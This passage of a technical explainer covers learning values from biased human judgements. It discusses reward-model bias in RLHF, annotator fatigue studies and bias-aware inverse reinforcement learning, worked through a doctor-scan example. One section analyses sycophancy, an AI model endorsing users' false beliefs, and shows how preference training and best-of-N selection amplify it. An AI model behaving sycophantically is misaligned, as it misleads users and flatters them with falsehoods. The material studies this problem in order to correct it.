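where x is the prompt, y is an answer and π0 is the starting model. The formula for rational inattention has the same form, with the doctor's habit in place of the starting model and the cost of attention in place of the penalty. An advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of answer 1 by exp(0.12/λ). If λ = 0.05, the odds rise elevenfold, and an even split between the two answers becomes about 92 to 8.

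Optimisation magnifies the raters' real preferences just as it magnifies their biases, so a small bias matters most where unbiased raters would be almost indifferent. In the last two columns of this table, unbiased raters would choose the better answer 52% of the time, and a bias against it lowers that to 49%.

| Penalty coefficient (λ) | Equally good answers: chance of the one the bias favours | Chance of the better answer, without bias | Chance of the better answer, with bias |
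|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 52% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 69% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 83% | 31% |

If unbiased raters would choose the better answer 60% of the time, a bias of three points hardly matters. Even at λ = 0.05, the assistant would still give that answer more than 99% of the time. The damage in any one conversation may therefore be small, but the same slight bias towards, say, longer answers can affect millions of conversations. These figures assume that the reward model fits each preference exactly and that optimisation reaches its ideal end point, both of which real training only approximates.

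Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values of f and δ for illustration. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that give immediate and unconditional emotional support, and they propose an audit plan, but they report no measurements of rater fatigue or distress. Public evidence of such strain comes mostly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who rank answers.

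The proposed audit would compare assistants' answers to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. Unusually strong emotional support on the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but it could also result from a company deliberately training its assistant to be warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a causal test needs either records of individual raters, which companies keep private, or controlled experiments.

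### When optimisation strengthens a tilt

*Sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false, is a better-studied example of a bias that training can magnify. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove under what conditions preference training increases it.

Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let q be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Under the policy formula above, optimisation changes that probability by

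q(1 − q)(M1 − M0)/Z

Here M1 is the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, M0 is the average over its corrections, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M1 exceeds M0. If every agreeing answer has a reward advantage of 0.12 and λ = 0.05, agreement rises from 40% to 88%, or from 1% to 10%. A model that never agreed will still never agree, because q(1 − q) is then zero.

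When optimisation is weak (large λ), the condition simplifies, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this reward gap to the labels. For each possible pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the reward gap is positive if and only if this average is positive.

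The average log-odds depend on how strong the preferences are as well as on how often agreement wins. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is awful, only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation (here, a λ above about 10.5) makes the assistant agree slightly less. With a smaller λ, the nine better answers outweigh the awful one and agreement increases. Engineers who want to predict the effect of strong optimisation therefore need to compare M1 with M0, because the average log-odds can have the wrong sign.

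The result about labels also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can take any form. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the raters exactly, the theorem guarantees a reward gap in the same direction as the tilt only when the tilt exceeds a margin of error. Suppose all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for these pairs are wrong by one percentage point on average. The margin is then 0.01/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.11, so a tilt of 0.12 is just large enough. With an average error of two points, the margin doubles, and a tilt of 0.12 is too small for the guarantee to apply.

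Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others.

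This is good evidence that a bias in the reward predicts the change in behaviour. It is less certain that the bias comes from raters, since a reward model may also favour a false answer because it fails to identify the true one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the increase, which is to subtract λ log(M1/M0) from the reward of agreeing answers. In the example with a uniform advantage, the amount subtracted is 0.12. To apply the correction, engineers need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief.

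### What studies of raters have measured

Whether labels are biased depends on how people behave when they compare or score hundreds of items. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found no sign in people's choices of the simplest order effect, a preference for whichever answer comes first. With the order randomised, people picked the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three AI models that judged the same kind of comparison favoured the second answer, one of them more than 60% of the time. Randomising the order also limits the harm from a preference for either position, because the preference helps and hurts each answer equally often, which turns the bias into noise.

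Earlier items can also affect ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they scored the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, and each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so any such effect would have fallen on different texts for different annotators. The design of a form, however, affects everyone who uses it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators found 40.0% of tweets offensive when they answered two questions on one screen, but 33.8% under another arrangement of the same questions.

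In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tracked how three students' labelling changed as they marked 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers read as a sign of working on autopilot. But labels in random order, mixed in the proportions of the finished dataset, would give runs of about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix of tweets could explain the increase.

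The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students worked. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar levels of energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students could not see one another's labels, but they may have been sitting together, and any conversation would have raised agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate. Most of the simultaneous work also came early in the project, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the general decline.

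Hidden repeats are a cleaner test because they compare a person with themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. They gave the same label both times for 61 and 67 items, respectively. One annotator's rate of calling items from 2026 papers "annoying" rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, but did not rise within either batch. This fits a change of standard between days better than tiredness during a session, which would have raised the rate within batches rather than between them. Two annotators are too few to show how common such changes are.

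Some people become less accurate within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who sorted small photographs into ten categories, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One attentive annotator was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers were looking for people whose accuracy changed, so this case shows that drift happens but not how often.

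In the largest experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gases. The first three suggested figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This had no meaningful effect on how they judged the next seven, which counts against lasting anchoring on an AI's early performance. Workers did reject fewer suggestions when each rejection meant typing in the right figure, a shift towards less work like the one the parole judges seemed to make. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

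The data used to train assistants may also contain errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated identical or similar material more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs in one dataset and 240 of 673 in the other. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second dataset, where raters judged how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

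Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters tend to be more permissive. The scale could produce part of this pattern, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale. The finding also does not show which group's verdicts were better.

Few of these raters were experts in what they judged. *CQA-Eval* (2025) had six physicians rate answers to clinical questions and randomised the question order within each batch so that fatigue would not distort comparisons between answers. This precaution is sensible, but it does not measure how much the physicians tired. The disputed evidence on fatigue in clinics and courts is still the closest guide to how much fatigue might change expert raters' judgments.

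### Why agreement does not reveal a shared bias

Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree, but a shared bias can produce as much agreement as accuracy does. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, independently of one another. Two raters then agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. If a shared bias makes them choose the worse answer 73% of the time, they still agree 61% of the time. A smaller bias can also raise agreement. If raters would otherwise split evenly and a shared bias makes them choose one answer 53% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 50.2%.

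Testing the reward model on held-out labels does not expose the bias if the labels come from the same raters. In the example with the even preference, a model that always predicts the favoured answer is right 53% of the time on these labels, while a model with the true reward is right at most 50% of the time. The model that has learned the bias therefore scores higher on the test.

This kind of test can also miss a serious loss of quality from ordinary noise. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on pairs of answers by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped in a small model and 33% in a larger one. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preferences,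 choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the reward model's scores still rose as the number of answers grew.

Raters may not notice when a label misstates their preference. Wu had 50 people compare answers and then explain their choices, but in 200 cases showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer for qualities that only it had. Real platforms do not swap answers, so the study does not measure how many labels are wrong, but it suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak check on those labels.

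Raters agree partly because of how companies choose and instruct them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a critique focused on whose values such training reflects, OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement on rankings and on flagging sensitive speech. Such selection removes careless raters, but it can also remove those who don't share a common bias.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare preference collection to survey research and content moderation. Drawing on OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, they argue that current practice falls short of survey standards because developers do not adequately establish what the questions measure, which population the raters represent, or how to combine and interpret the raters' answers. Developers also tell raters in advance what counts as a good response, then filter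 out or merge disagreements. If the instructions put too much weight on thoroughness, for example, all the raters may favour long responses. Raters can also come to share a bias when they see the same AI suggestions, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may then make the labels look better than they are.

AI judges are not an independent check on human raters if they share the raters' biases. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, people chose the longer of two answers in 60.2% of comparisons, and the AI judges did so in 64.9%. Longer answers may be better, so neither figure proves a bias. But if length does mislead people, an AI judge that agrees with them will seem to confirm their mistake.

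Researchers can detect a bias that raters share when conditions such as question order or shift length vary, or when the true answer is known. Outside researchers can rarely make these comparisons for a deployed assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

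## Learning values with an explicit model of the bias

A *structured bias model* represents a particular error, such as a shifted belief, separately from the demonstrator's values. The learner writes the error into the choice rule and infers the values and the error together. With R for the reward function and b for the strength of the bias, the Bayesian form is

P(R, b | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

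The first factor on the right is the probability that a person with those values and that bias would make the recorded choices. The other two are the learner's prior beliefs about the values and the bias. Ordinary IRL is the special case where the learner fixes b at zero.

For the anchored doctor, the log-odds of a scan become

β((p − δx)V − c)

where x is 1 if the triage note mentions heart failure and 0 if it doesn't. The new parameter δ is the amount by which the mention lowers the doctor's estimate of the risk.

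### Repairing the scan example

Suppose a hospital has records of two comparable groups of patients, all with p = 0.2, and the notes mention heart failure in only one group. The doctor scans 73% of the patients without the mention and 50% of those with it. If the learner knows that c = 1 and β = 1, each group gives it one equation:

- Without the mention, 1 = 0.2V − 1, so V = 10.
- With the mention, 0 = (0.2 − δ) × 10 − 1, so δ = 0.1.

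The learner has recovered both the doctor's true values and the size of the anchor. With 100 patients in each group, the standard errors are about 1.1 for V and 0.02 for δ. A machine that acts on these values scans every patient whose risk is above 10%, whether or not the note mentions heart failure.

If every note mentions heart failure, the learner has only the second equation, which reduces to (0.2 − δ)V = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy it:

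| Value of finding a clot (V) | Belief shift (δ) | Scan rate with the mention | Scan rate if nurses stopped mentioning heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50% | 73% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 50% | 95% |

Ten thousand more patients of the same kind would not help the learner choose between these rows. Patients at other levels of risk would help if the learner knew β and knew that the mention subtracts the same amount from every estimate, but not if the mention shrinks every estimate in proportion, as in the earlier example. Data on what the doctor does without the mention would help, since the three explanations predict different behavior in that case, as the last column of the table shows.

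Even with both groups, the learner has to assume that the doctor judges the risk correctly when the note doesn't mention heart failure. The two scan rates fit a doctor with V = 10 who believes the risks are 20% and 10%. They fit just as well with a doctor with V = 5 who believes the risks are 40% and 20%, and who therefore overestimates the risk when the note doesn't mention heart failure. Choosing the first explanation requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

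The groups must also be comparable. If nurses mention heart failure more often when a clot is less likely, the true risk in that group might be 15%. The learner would still infer V = 10, because that estimate comes from the other group, but it would attribute the whole shift of 0.1 to bias when half of it was justified.

### False beliefs and temptation

Most of the basic designs date from 2015 to 2022. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who have false beliefs and give in to temptation. Their learner jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs, how noisy their choices are, and how they discount delayed rewards.

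The model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and the delay in days, a person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values the $110 at $55 and takes the $100. Thirty days in advance, the same person values the $100 at $3.23 and the $110 at $3.44, and so plans to wait. A *naive* person does not foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* one does and avoids the temptation.

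In the main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The person eats at a doughnut shop on two trips, and on a third takes a longer route to a vegetarian café, avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter one. A noisy-rational learner infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. The learner with the bias model assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to take a detour to avoid temptation.

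Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error is 7 points, so people in general may be evenly split, and the result only weakly supports the model. It still counts against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often.

False beliefs create the same ambiguity as in the scan example. If the person walks past a closed noodle shop, they may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The learner gives noodles a high value only together with a strong belief by the person that the shop was open. When the trips don't show which explanation is right, the learner keeps both and assigns each a probability. This is safer than picking one, but a machine that has to act on the result still needs more evidence.

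The researchers had no independent record of what the imaginary person wanted, so they could only compare the model with other people's opinions. They describe finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### Changing parts of the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided this difficulty by simulating the demonstrators, which let them compare each inferred reward function with the true one. They started from the equation that a perfectly rational planner solves:

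W(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γW(s′)]

Here W(s) is the value of being in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions become more likely, not certain | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
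| Probabilities of outcomes | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
| Rewards | Losses weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Discount factor or planning horizon | Later rewards count for less, or not at all | Myopia |

They tested these and other biases in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions. For every type of bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let a learner that correctly modeled the bias infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational demonstrator. They had expected rational demonstrators to be the most informative. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

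Bias can help a learner infer a person's reward function, because a rational person may behave the same way under many different ones. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on the reward, and the learner gained about half the information it needed to identify the right one.

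Similarly, in the scan example, a doctor who makes no random errors scans every patient with p = 0.2 as long as V is above 5, so a learner cannot distinguish V = 8 from V = 80. Suppose a mention of heart failure lowers this doctor's estimate to 0.1, so that the doctor scans patients with the mention only if V is above 10. If V = 8, the doctor scans only the patients without the mention, and a learner that knows about the anchor can infer that V lies between 5 and 10.

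Chan and colleagues found that a learner that wrongly assumed biased demonstrators were noisy-rational could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. The wrong model worsened the learner's conclusions by much more than they varied from one bias to another when it modelled each bias correctly.

Their results also suggest that the model of the bias need not be perfect. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This fits the theorem of Hong and colleagues, in which a smaller error in the model puts a tighter limit on the error in the reward. But assuming the wrong strength can also be worse than making no correction. Suppose every note mentions heart failure, and the true shift is 0.1. A learner that assumes a shift of 0.05 infers V = 6.7, which is better than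 the uncorrected 5. A learner that assumes a shift of 0.15 infers V = 20, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected value.

### Deviations that a person repeats

The models so far require the researcher to know what kind of error to expect. Laidlaw and Dragan assume only that people repeat their deviations. In the ordinary noisy-rational model, a person makes a fresh random choice each time. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* instead has the person choose a whole policy:

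p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy π can expect to earn. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person who has a slightly bad policy sticks to it. If someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row, the noisy-rational model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. The policy distribution predicts the longer route again.

In a simplified version for doctors, 73% always scan patients with p = 0.2 and 27% never do. A learner watches one doctor decline to scan ten such patients. If the learner treated the ten choices as independent, it would put the probability of a doctor with V = 10 doing this at about two in a million, and would conclude that V is much lower. Under the policy distribution, the probability is 27%, and the ten refusals count as a single piece of evidence.

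Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game where two players cook and deliver soup together. The noisy-rational model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's play in the same kitchens, although it had less than three minutes of each game to learn a player's habits from.

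The researchers knew the reward in these games and did not try to infer it. They argue that if a model cannot predict people's behavior when the reward is known, it has no chance of finding the right reward when it is unknown. That is a good reason to distrust the noisy-rational model in such settings, but it isn't evidence that the replacement recovers values correctly.

The policy distribution also has no term for an error that many people share. It treats each doctor's habits as a separate draw from policies that cluster around good ones. This keeps one stubborn doctor from outweighing the rest, but it cannot correct a bias that affects the whole hospital. If an anchor leads half the doctors never to scan patients with p = 0.2, and the other half always to scan them, the learner infers V = 5, just as the noisy-rational learner does.

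### Fixing the values to measure the bias

Another way to separate values from bias is to take the values as given. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets an investigator state what a doctor ought to value and then infer how the doctor's behaviour departs from those values. The model's three main parameters are how readily the doctor departs from a default choice, how optimistic the doctor's picture of the world is, and how far the doctor's beliefs adapt to new evidence. The model's rule for choosing actions has the same form as the rational inattention formula for tired experts.

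In a simulation, doctors could pay for repeated tests before deciding whether a patient was ill. Each test was right 70% of the time, and the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a right one. A well-calibrated doctor waited for three positive tests before diagnosing the disease, while two biased doctors diagnosed it after two. One of them overestimated how much the tests revealed, and the other interpreted the tests correctly but required too little evidence.

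If half of the patients are ill, two positive tests make the disease 84% likely and three make it 93% likely. A doctor who thinks the tests are right 80% of the time would put the probability at 94% after two. This doctor could care just as much about mistakes as a well-calibrated one and still stop testing too early.

Ordinary IRL could not distinguish the biased doctors, but the model with the bias parameters could. Ordinary IRL estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered 2.7 times as much as a right one to the first doctor and 2.6 times as much to the second. Both estimates understated how much the doctors cared about mistakes.

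Jarrett and colleagues then applied the method to 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, whose clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The clinicians appeared optimistic overall, but close to neutral for women, patients over 75 and carriers of a gene that raises the risk of the disease. The researchers note that this caution is consistent with medical knowledge about risk factors.

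These results depend on the values the investigators chose, which were 1 for the cost of a brain scan and 2.5 for the reward for reaching more than 90% certainty. In the scan example, an investigator who fixes V at 10 would infer a shift of 0.1 from a record in which every note mentions heart failure. But if the doctors actually have V = 5, they have made no mistake, and the investigator has mistaken their values for a bias. Jarrett and colleagues accept this limit and present their parameters as an "as-if" description of behaviour, not as a finding about what happens in a clinician's head.

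### Demonstrators who are still learning

All of these models treat the bias as a stable trait. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead covers demonstrators whose errors fade as they gain experience. These demonstrators choose by estimating what each option is worth. Their estimates are wrong at first and then approach the truth, but the value learner sees only their choices.

If the person is noisy-rational about their current estimates, the learner can simply infer values from how often the person has chosen each option, as it would if those estimates never changed. The paper proves an upper bound on the resulting error, with one part due to the finite number of choices and the other to the person's average past error. If the person's errors over t decisions add up to about √t, their average error is about 1/√t, which is 0.1 after 100 decisions and 0.01 after 10,000. The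 bound becomes loose when the person hardly ever chooses one of the options.

The paper also considers the weaker assumption that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The learner can then find the best option but not how much better it is than the others. For example, a person who always picks the first option might value only that one, or might value all the options equally. A trainee who soon learns to scan every patient with p = 0.2 reveals only that V is at least 5.

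The first result depends on estimates that converge to the truth, so it suits a trainee doctor better than one whose judgments are anchored. Experience does not seem to remove every bias. In the German sentencing experiments, the experienced judges were as anchored as the junior lawyers. If a person's error settles above zero, the second part of the limit never disappears.

### Several imperfect experts

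Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people err. Engineers instead declare, for each demonstrator k, the most reward ε(k) that the demonstrator could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps every reward function that satisfies

best possible reward − reward earned by demonstrator k ≤ ε(k), for every k

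Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can converge on the right reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' combined strengths cover enough situations.

They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. With all 20 demonstrators, this shortfall was 0.043 for their method and 0.550 for maximum-entropy IRL, which had barely improved as they added demonstrators. In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version and 50% for guessing.

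In both tests, each demonstrator knew something the others didn't. Doctors who share an anchor or a regional habit would not complement one another this way.

The declared limits also serve much of the purpose of a bias model. The anchored doctor, who scans half of the patients with p = 0.2, loses an average of 0.5 units per patient. If engineers declare a limit of 0.5, V can be anything from 0 to 10. Adding a second doctor, who has no anchor and a limit of 0.27, narrows the range to between 3.2 and 10, which still includes the true value. If the engineers had trusted the anchored doctor more and declared a limit of 0.3, that doctor's choices alone would have restricted V to between 2 and 8, which excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually.

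### Matching the model to the error

The errors reported in doctors and judges call for different terms in the model, and each term needs its own kind of data.

| Expert error | Term in the model | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an early cue | A belief shift δ when the cue is present | Comparable cases with and without the cue |
| Fatigue or workload | A cost of attention λ that varies with workload, and a habitual choice rate | Times and workloads, cases at several levels of risk, and similar cases for tired and rested experts |
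| Regional habits of practice | A term that all experts in a region share | Experts who move, identical written cases for several regions, and records of local costs and equipment |

To fit a belief shift for the triage note, the learner needs records of the wording the doctor read. From only the diagnosis and the test results, it could not separate δ from V.

The Swedish nurses' overlapping shifts are close to ideal for studying fatigue, because tired and rested nurses took calls from the same queue. A learner can use such data even while decision fatigue is disputed. If tiredness makes no difference, the estimates of λ will be about the same at the start and end of a shift.

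In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes a simpler repair, replacing the constant β with a function β(s) of the situation. This would be enough for an expert who only becomes more erratic when tired, but not for the doctor with a scanning habit, because no single V fits that doctor's rested and tired choices, whatever values β takes. The misfit would at least give the learner evidence that something other than noise had changed.

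Two recent methods model the expert's thinking more directly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a person pays attention to from the person's actions. They show that their method differs systematically from ordinary IRL, and they apply it to driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The drivers in this test were AI agents, so the test shows that the method can handle realistic scenes, but not that it can measure a human expert's attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) takes up the related idea that how far ahead people look depends on the situation.

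A regional term lets the learner assume that doctors everywhere share the same values while their beliefs differ by region. In the earlier example, fitting V separately for each region gave 11.9 for region A and 3.0 for region B. If the learner instead fits a single V and assumes that the regional errors average to zero, it gets V = 7.5, with believed risks of 32% in region A and 8% in region B.

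That assumption fails if doctors across the country are biased in the same direction, as most cardiologists were on defibrillators. If the true V is 10, the believed risks in the two regions average only 15%, and the regional term leaves this shared error in the inferred values. Correcting it requires evidence beyond the doctors' choices, such as a region where their beliefs are known to match the outcomes.

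Data on doctors who move help the learner separate a doctor's own style from the influence of the region. If a doctor's scan rate rises from 40% to 67% after moving from region B to region A, the increase is 1.1 of the 1.8 units of log-odds between the regions. If the move didn't change the doctor's values, those 1.1 units belong in the regional term. They could still reflect easier access to scans rather than a different belief, so the learner also needs records of queues and equipment.

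Differences between environments can also help a learner infer the reward itself. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the consequences of actions differ enough between environments, a reward function learned from those environments will transfer to new ones, even if the learner cannot completely identify the true reward.

### Learning the bias from data

A researcher who fits one of these terms has to guess the bias correctly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this guess by having a neural network learn how the demonstrator plans. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the demonstrator will do. After training it, the researchers can use it to infer the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour on a map.

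Any reward function can explain any behaviour under some planner, so learning a demonstrator's rewards and bias together requires further assumptions. One method assumed that the demonstrator has the same bias in every task. One version of this method also had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks. Another version had no true rewards, but its network started as a rational planner and was then adjusted to fit the demonstrator.

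They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including myopic, overconfident and easily tempted ones, with and without noise. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a machine earns by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| What the learner does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes the demonstrator is noisy-rational | 79.7% |
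| Learns the bias, with the true rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learns the bias, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learns the bias with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network was an imperfect planner, and its planning errors lowered the score more than the added flexibility raised it. With an unbiased demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner assumed that everyone was optimal, yet it also scored between 87% and 99% with the five biased demonstrators who had no noise. In this task, the learner mostly needed to find the best location on the map, and most biased demonstrators still went there. With a noisy-rational demonstrator, the exact planner's score fell to 9%.

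Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between flexible methods and knowledge of particular human biases. Better networks would reduce the planning errors but would not remove the need for the extra assumptions.

### When the bias term absorbs real values

The learner with neither aid had the lowest score but made the best predictions, so checking a bias model by its predictions would have favoured the worst of these learners. On new maps with the same rewards, that learner predicted 72% of the unbiased demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the next best method. Its network had learned to imitate the demonstrator almost without using the reward function, so the inferred rewards could be nearly meaningless. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

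A bias term with too much freedom has the same effect in the scan example. If δ can take any value, even V = 50 fits the anchored doctor's scan rate of 50%, as long as the doctor believes the risk is 2%. Giving every patient a separate δ would make the problem worse, because the learner could explain each missing scan as a misjudgement without lowering V.

A simple bias term can also absorb a legitimate concern. Suppose scans are harder on patients with severe heart failure, whom nurses are more likely to mention as having it, so that the true cost of a scan is 2 for the patients with the mention and 1 for the others. A doctor with V = 10 who judges every risk correctly then has these log-odds of scanning a patient with the mention:

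10p − 2

The anchored doctor subtracts 0.1 from every risk and faces a cost of 1, which gives log-odds of 10(p − 0.1) − 1, also equal to 10p − 2. The two doctors therefore have the same choice probabilities at every level of risk. A learner whose model includes a belief shift but no extra cost will therefore classify the first doctor's concern as an error.

The mistake would affect patients whose notes contain the mention and whose risk is between 10% and 20%. The doctor usually doesn't scan these patients. A machine should scan them if the doctor is anchored, but should follow the doctor if scans really are harder on them. Data on how well patients tolerate scans could separate the two explanations, as could leaving the mention out of some notes at random.

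## Weighting doubtful judgements and collecting better data

Researchers can model a bias explicitly only if they know which error to expect and have data to estimate its size. Otherwise, they can still give less weight to the judgements they trust least, or collect judgements that are less prone to error. The noisy-rational model already allows this kind of weighting, because a low β makes a judgement weak evidence about values.

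### Reliability by type of feedback and by rater

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate β to each of three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and decisions about when to stop a robot. They gave the demonstrator a known reward function and chose the β that best explained the resulting feedback. In simulated navigation tasks, the rewards inferred with the fitted β were better than those inferred with the usual default of 1, especially when the demonstrator was very noisy.

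Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. In the scan example, a doctor with V = 10 and c = 1 who sees a patient with p = 0.2 will mistakenly skip the scan with a probability of 27% when β is 1, 4.7% when β is 3, and about 1 in 22,000 when β is 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 will almost rule out the true values after a single such error. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. That advice suits small datasets like theirs, in which the learner had only five pieces of feedback. With a long record and a known scan cost, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 when the doctor's β is 1 also gets the values wrong, inferring V = 15 instead of 10.

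They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with myopia and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimism. Optimism is the closest of the three to anchoring because it distorts beliefs about what will happen. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied across reward functions, so calibrating it on a known reward did little to help with an unknown one.

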